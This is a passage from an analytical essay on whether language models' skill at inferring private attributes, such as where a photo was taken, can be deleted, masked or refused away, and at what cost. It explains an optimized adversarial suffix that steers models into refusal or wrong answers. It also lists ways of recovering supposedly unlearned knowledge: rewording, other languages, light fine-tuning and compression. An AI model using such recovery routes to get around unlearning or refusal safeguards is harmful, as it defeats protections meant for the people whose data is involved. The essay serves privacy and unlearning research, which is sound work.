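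One of the masking experiments on Los Angeles streets shows that accuracy can survive masking and still be easy to remove. The version of CLIP adapted with LoRA kept at least 90% of its accuracy when the researchers removed the vegetation. But LoRA only adds new weights to the model, so discarding them restores the original CLIP with all its earlier abilities. Accuracy then falls from 78% to 39%. This case is unusually easy because the model learned the skill last and in separate weights.

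### What text edits leave behind

In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that anonymization is "inherently limited" because a model can still infer personal attributes from altered text by reasoning, and that developers can't weaken a model's reasoning without making the model less useful. They don't test the second claim in their experiments, since they assume that the person under threat can change only the text.

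Their results do show how much accuracy remains after a good text edit. Their anonymizer, TRACE, uses one model's attention weights to find the words that matter most to an inference. A second model writes out how it would reach the inference and then rewrites the text to block those steps. On synthetic comments, TRACE lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 57.1% to 18.5%, a plain retention of 0.32.

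Much of that remaining accuracy is guessing. The researchers also report how often an attacker would succeed by guessing at random whenever the model refuses to answer. In a test where Llama refused every time, the figure was 13.5%, which is therefore the accuracy of random guessing alone. Subtracting it from both of Llama's accuracy figures gives an adjusted retention of (18.5 − 13.5)/(57.1 − 13.5), or 0.11. The same calculation gives 0.19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a second set of synthetic profiles, Llama's adjusted retention was higher, at 0.41, so text edits sometimes leave a substantial ability to infer.

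The results for separate attributes follow the same pattern. After the edits, Llama 2 13B's accuracy fell from 73.6% to 6.9% on location and from 83.8% to 15.0% on place of birth. It fell less on gender, from 79.3% to 52.8%, and on income, from 51.3% to 41.3%. Yan and colleagues consider attributes with few options especially risky because the model still gives an answer, which an attacker can collect in bulk. But if the comments came equally from men and women, random guessing would get gender right 50% of the time, so an attacker who collected thousands of answers at 52.8% accuracy would learn very little about anyone. Residual accuracy was highest for gender and income, where it is the weakest evidence of reasoning because there are few options to guess from.

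### Facts supplied in the prompt

A different argument supports the deletion claim. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, point out that a user can put deleted knowledge back by writing it in the prompt. In their example, a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Its developers delete the concept of a tiger perfectly, leaving the model as if it had never encountered one. If a user then describes a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developers would also have to delete "big" and "striped", and the model would lose the concept of a zebra.

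The paper makes this argument conceptually, without experiments. It covers developers who want to keep a model from producing forbidden content, and explicitly excludes unlearning for privacy. In the street photograph example, a user who can already explain what yellow plates mean needs the model less. A model with web search is a greater problem, because it can look up the fact even if the user doesn't know that the fact matters.

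Some experiments support the premise that models can use knowledge they have not stored. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models whose training text lacked cues to specific entities. When the researchers put the facts they needed in the prompt, these models answered questions and checked claims better than ordinary ones. Deleting stored facts from a model that has a search tool may therefore achieve little.

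None of this follows from residual accuracy, because the argument applies equally to a model whose accuracy falls to zero under a mask, provided it can use a description it reads. The resupply test relies on the same ability, but in that test, the model's use of the ability is evidence that it needed the facts.

### Abilities that outlast their examples

A model may also learn a general skill from particular examples and keep the skill after it loses the examples. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call such a skill a *derived capability*. They imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems. The company demands that the developer remove the solutions from the model. Afterwards the model can't reproduce any of them, but it is still better at mathematics than it was before training on them.

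Similarly, a model trained on a million captioned street photographs may learn to recognize regional building styles, which then helps with streets it has never seen. Deleting its memory of every caption might leave that skill intact.

Yet Yoon and colleagues don't conclude that derived capabilities are permanent. They define unlearning by comparison with a model that never had the data. Let D be all the training data and F the part to forget. Θ′ is the model after unlearning, and Θ_R is a model retrained from scratch on D without F. Because training involves chance, they compare the distributions 𝓛 of models that each procedure would produce:

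Dist(𝓛(Θ′), 𝓛(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

Dist is a chosen measure of difference, and τ is the largest difference allowed. If the retrained model is worse at mathematics, a properly unlearned model must be worse too. If the retrained model is just as good at mathematics because it learned the skill from other data, unlearning F should not change that skill.

A derived capability therefore supports a limited version of the deletion claim, that removing the content of the examples is not enough to remove the capability. Yoon and colleagues also cite experiments with deliberately corrupted training data, in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the behavior the data had caused. These failures are evidence about current methods, since a model retrained without that data would not have learned the behavior from it.

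Masking can't show where a skill came from. A model that recognizes building styles will do well on photographs with blurred signs, whether it learned those styles from one removable collection, such as street views, or from the whole internet. Researchers could find out by training two small models, one with street views and one without, and comparing them on the same photographs.

### Newer models with less skill at locating photographs

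Sean Goedecke's *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* found that o3 located photographs more accurately than two later and generally more capable OpenAI models. If this ability came from general reasoning alone, the later models should have done better. The test used 200 photographs from three public collections, nearly all of them outdoor scenes. The table gives each model's median error and the number of photographs it placed within a given distance.

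| Model | Median error | Within 25 km | Within 100 km | Within 500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 83 km | 58 | 109 | 176 |
| GPT-5.4 | 163 km | 26 | 74 | 148 |
| GPT-5.5 | 157 km | 39 | 77 | 161 |

The long prompt that Piper wrote for o3 doesn't explain the model's lead. With that prompt, o3's median error rose to 102 km.

Goedecke gives no margins of error. With 200 photographs, chance could produce a gap of about 8 percentage points between equally good models. The 16-point gap between o3 and GPT-5.4 in guesses within 25 km is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 9.5-point gap between o3 and GPT-5.5 is less certain.

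Because the photographs are public, o3 may also have memorized more of them. Goedecke replies that the models would have scored higher if they had memorized the locations, and that the comparison is useful even if they had. But if they had, the comparison is useful only if all three models memorized about the same amount.

The scores don't show what caused the decline. OpenAI may have trained the newer models on fewer photographs with known locations, or changed how they process images. It may also have made them more cautious about naming exact places, in which case they could still have the skill.

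Still, the comparison weakens the idea that skill at this inference rises automatically with general ability. The models' very different success at naming Piper from her unpublished writing is also evidence against that idea. But the comparison doesn't refute the claim that removing the skill would reduce general ability, because GPT-5.5 still placed 161 of the 200 photographs within 500 km, far above any plausible floor. Nor did anyone make GPT-5.5 by removing a skill from o3. The comparison shows that a newer model can be weaker at this skill, but not that engineers know how to produce that result.

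### Separating recall from reasoning inside a model

The cost claim would be more plausible if recall and reasoning used the same parts of a model. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a difference in four small open models. GPT-4o rated each question in a large test from 0 (pure recall) to 1 (pure reasoning). The researchers then averaged a model's internal activations h over the questions of each type and subtracted:

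r = mean(h for reasoning questions) − mean(h for recall questions)

The resulting direction r separated the two types of question across several subjects and languages. To test whether it affected the answers, the researchers added a multiple of it while a model was working:

h′ = h + αr

α was positive for reasoning questions and negative for recall questions. The largest gains were in Gemma 2 9B, whose accuracy rose from 29.2% to 44.7% on the test's reasoning questions and from 37.5% to 50.1% on its recall questions. Most other gains were a few percentage points, and in two cases there was no gain.

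The separation between recall and reasoning is a matter of degree. In Llama 3 8B, a question's position along r correlated strongly with GPT-4o's rating (0.84, where 1 is perfect), with no gap between recall and reasoning questions. Programming tasks, which need both, fell near the boundary, and naming a country from a photograph probably would too. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, and most of the questions had short answers. Wang and colleagues, in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, also found different internal patterns for knowledge-heavy and reasoning-heavy tests, but they don't claim that these patterns cause the answers or that the two abilities are strictly separate.

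Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, went further and changed the model's weights. Their method uses *curvature*, or how sharply the model's prediction error rises when its weights move in some direction. If thousands of different texts rely on the same direction, moving along it raises the error on all of them, so its average curvature is high. If a direction serves only one memorized passage, moving along it greatly raises the error on that passage but barely affects the other texts, so its average curvature is low. Removing low-curvature directions should therefore remove memorized passages first, even without a list of those passages.

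For each weight matrix W that they edited, the researchers estimated curvature from two other matrices. A records how the inputs to W vary together, and G does the same for the error signals at its output. They used the eigenvectors of these matrices, U_A and U_G, to rewrite W in new coordinates:

C = U_Gᵀ W U_A

The estimated curvature for entry C_ij is λ_i μ_j, the product of the matching eigenvalues of G and A. In three layers of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, the researchers kept the entries with the largest products until these made up 60% of the sum of all products. They set the other entries to zero and converted the result back into weights. The table shows how much of its original score the edited model kept.

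| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

These retention figures are not corrected for guessing, which inflates them on tests with few possible answers. The contrast between facts supplied in the prompt and facts recalled from memory is still informative, because the model must understand the question in both cases.

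After the edit, the model's accuracy changed by only a few points on common facts, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% of its original value on rarer ones, such as who runs a company. If the same is true of knowledge about streets, a similar edit would remove obscure facts about roadside posts before common facts about climate.

The loss of arithmetic makes it harder to separate facts from reasoning. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same correct steps as the original and then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. A model with this fault might correctly recall when the first iPhone came out and still get the commenter's age wrong. That would prevent an unwanted inference, but the model would also lack a skill that people need every day.

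The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Merullo and colleagues don't claim that the memorized passages are permanently gone, and they can only speculate about why arithmetic suffers. But the experiment is evidence that a model can lose stored facts without its logical reasoning suffering to the same extent.

Another way to measure how much stored facts contribute is to change the world the questions describe. *SynthWorlds* (2025) builds two collections of documents with the same connections between entries, one about real things and one in which knowledge of the real world is useless. Questions in the two worlds need equally difficult reasoning. Models did better on the real-world questions, and letting them consult the documents narrowed the gap without closing it. Their success on those questions therefore depended partly on stored facts.

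Developers can also keep a subject out of a model from the start by filtering the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for one hazardous subject in models with 6.9 billion parameters. These models knew much less about the subject than a model trained on the unfiltered data, but could still use information about it in the prompt, as we would expect from the argument in *UnUnlearning*. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

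This is the strongest evidence here that a domain can be absent from a model that otherwise works normally. Filtering would be harder for locations than for a hazardous specialty, which has its own vocabulary that a filter can detect, because evidence about places is spread across travel writing, news reports, gardening advice and family photo captions.

### The cost of deleting shared facts

A fact that helps to locate a photograph usually has other uses. Knowledge of number plates helps people who rent cars abroad, translators need dialect words, and gardeners and ecologists need to know where plants grow. Removing these facts from a model would also affect abilities that people want to keep. Removal may therefore be possible but do too much harm to those abilities to be worthwhile, and researchers can measure that harm.

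Researchers would first need a reference model, ideally one retrained without the relevant data, though Yoon and colleagues accept a stated substitute when retraining is impractical. They should then test useful tasks ranging from those closely related to the deleted facts to those unrelated to them. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, scored harmless topics from the same science separately from unrelated subjects. Averaging all the scores could hide a severe loss in a small, closely related field.

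Let a₀ and a₁ be accuracy at the unwanted inference before and after deletion, with floor f. Let u₀ and u₁ be the scores on a useful task, with floor g. Then:

removal = 1 − (a₁ − f)/(a₀ − f)

cost = 1 − (u₁ − g)/(u₀ − g)

The total cost is an average over the useful tasks, with a weight for how much each task matters. These invented results show what happens as engineers delete more:

| Facts deleted | Photographs placed in the right country | Plates explained to drivers | Plants named for gardeners | Engine faults found |
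|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 90% | 75% | 70% |
| Plates and posts | 71% | 20% | 75% | 70% |
| Also dialects and building styles | 52% | 19% | 74% | 69% |
| Also plants and climate | 18% | 19% | 22% | 68% |

With a floor of 10% for photographs, removal rises from 0.13 to 0.40 and then to 0.89. The model finds engine faults almost as well as before, so its general reasoning is intact, but it has lost most of its usefulness to gardeners.

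Whether this supports the cost claim depends on how the tasks are weighted. With a floor of zero for the useful tasks, and weights of 20% for plates, 30% for plants and 50% for engine faults, the full deletion lowers the weighted total by 0.38. For a company whose chatbot only helps mechanics, plates and plants might count for 1% each, and the same deletion would lower the total by 0.04. The weights depend on what people use the model for, so they can't be determined by experiment.

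The loss of general ability also depends on how precise the unwanted inference is. People who want to hide their home address may not care whether a model can recognize their country. Broad knowledge of plants and climate helps a model identify the country more than the street, so deleting narrower facts might give these people useful protection with less loss of general ability. The comparison should therefore use the distance at which the inference becomes harmful.

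Engineers might also be able to remove one use of a fact and keep another. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) found in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* that different sets of weights support the same fact in different tasks. A model that learned a fact in one task during training often could not use it in another. If this extends to pictures, a model might no longer link yellow plates to the Netherlands when given a street photo, but still answer a driver's question about Dutch plates.

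The same finding makes deletion harder to verify, since a direct question about plates may not test the weights that the model uses for photographs. Elhelo and colleagues also found that written reasoning works partly by engaging weights tied to other tasks. A model that writes out its reasoning might therefore recover the fact by first describing the plates in words. This fits the improvement in recall that Gekhman and colleagues found.

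A developer could reduce the loss of usefulness by moving shared facts into a database. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could give trusted users access to knowledge that the model lacks. A plant database would restore most of the model's usefulness to gardeners, but anyone with access could also use it to work out where photographs were taken.

### Refusal and what remains behind it

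Yan and colleagues' full method, TRACE-RPS, lowers accuracy much further than text edits alone because it makes the model refuse. Its second part, RPS, adds a short string of text, s, to the end of the user's comments. A search program changes parts of the string at random and keeps the version with the highest score:

J(s) = log p(first word is "I") + β · log p(second word signals refusal, given "I")

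Here p is the model's probability, β sets the importance of the second word, and the refusal words are "cannot" and "apologize". A string with a high score makes the model likely to begin its answer with "I cannot". The search needs the model's output probabilities, so the researchers ran it on open models.

The edits and the string together reduced accuracy from around 50% to below 5%. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 57.1% to zero. An attacker who guesses whenever the model refuses would still be right about 13 to 16% of the time.

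The silencing claim is true of RPS by construction, because RPS adds a string to the comments and does not change the model's weights. Used alone, it lowered the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 53.7% to 1.7%. Deleting the string restores the original comments, and the model's accuracy returns to 53.7%.

Qwen 2.5 7B could begin with a refusal and then name the attribute anyway. For that model, the researchers instead searched for strings that would lead it to a wrong answer. These strings lowered its accuracy from 57.5% to 10.3%.

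Developers can also train a model to refuse. This changes the weights, so a user can't undo it by deleting a few words. But the training rewards the model for declining to answer, which it can do even when it has worked out the answer. Yoon and colleagues classify such training as behavior control, not unlearning. They cite studies in which rewording a question, asking it in another language or training the model slightly more brought back supposedly forgotten information. Even compressing a model's weights to save memory has had this effect, and since compression can't teach a model facts, the model must have kept the information.

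Reliable refusal may be enough protection for a company that runs a model on its own servers. But it doesn't settle the dispute, because the deletion and cost claims could each still be true or false. A model trained to refuse may have zero accuracy on all photographs, masked or not, and still be able to locate most of them. To check, researchers could adapt Deeb and Roger's retraining attack by training the model to answer location questions again for some countries and testing it on the others.
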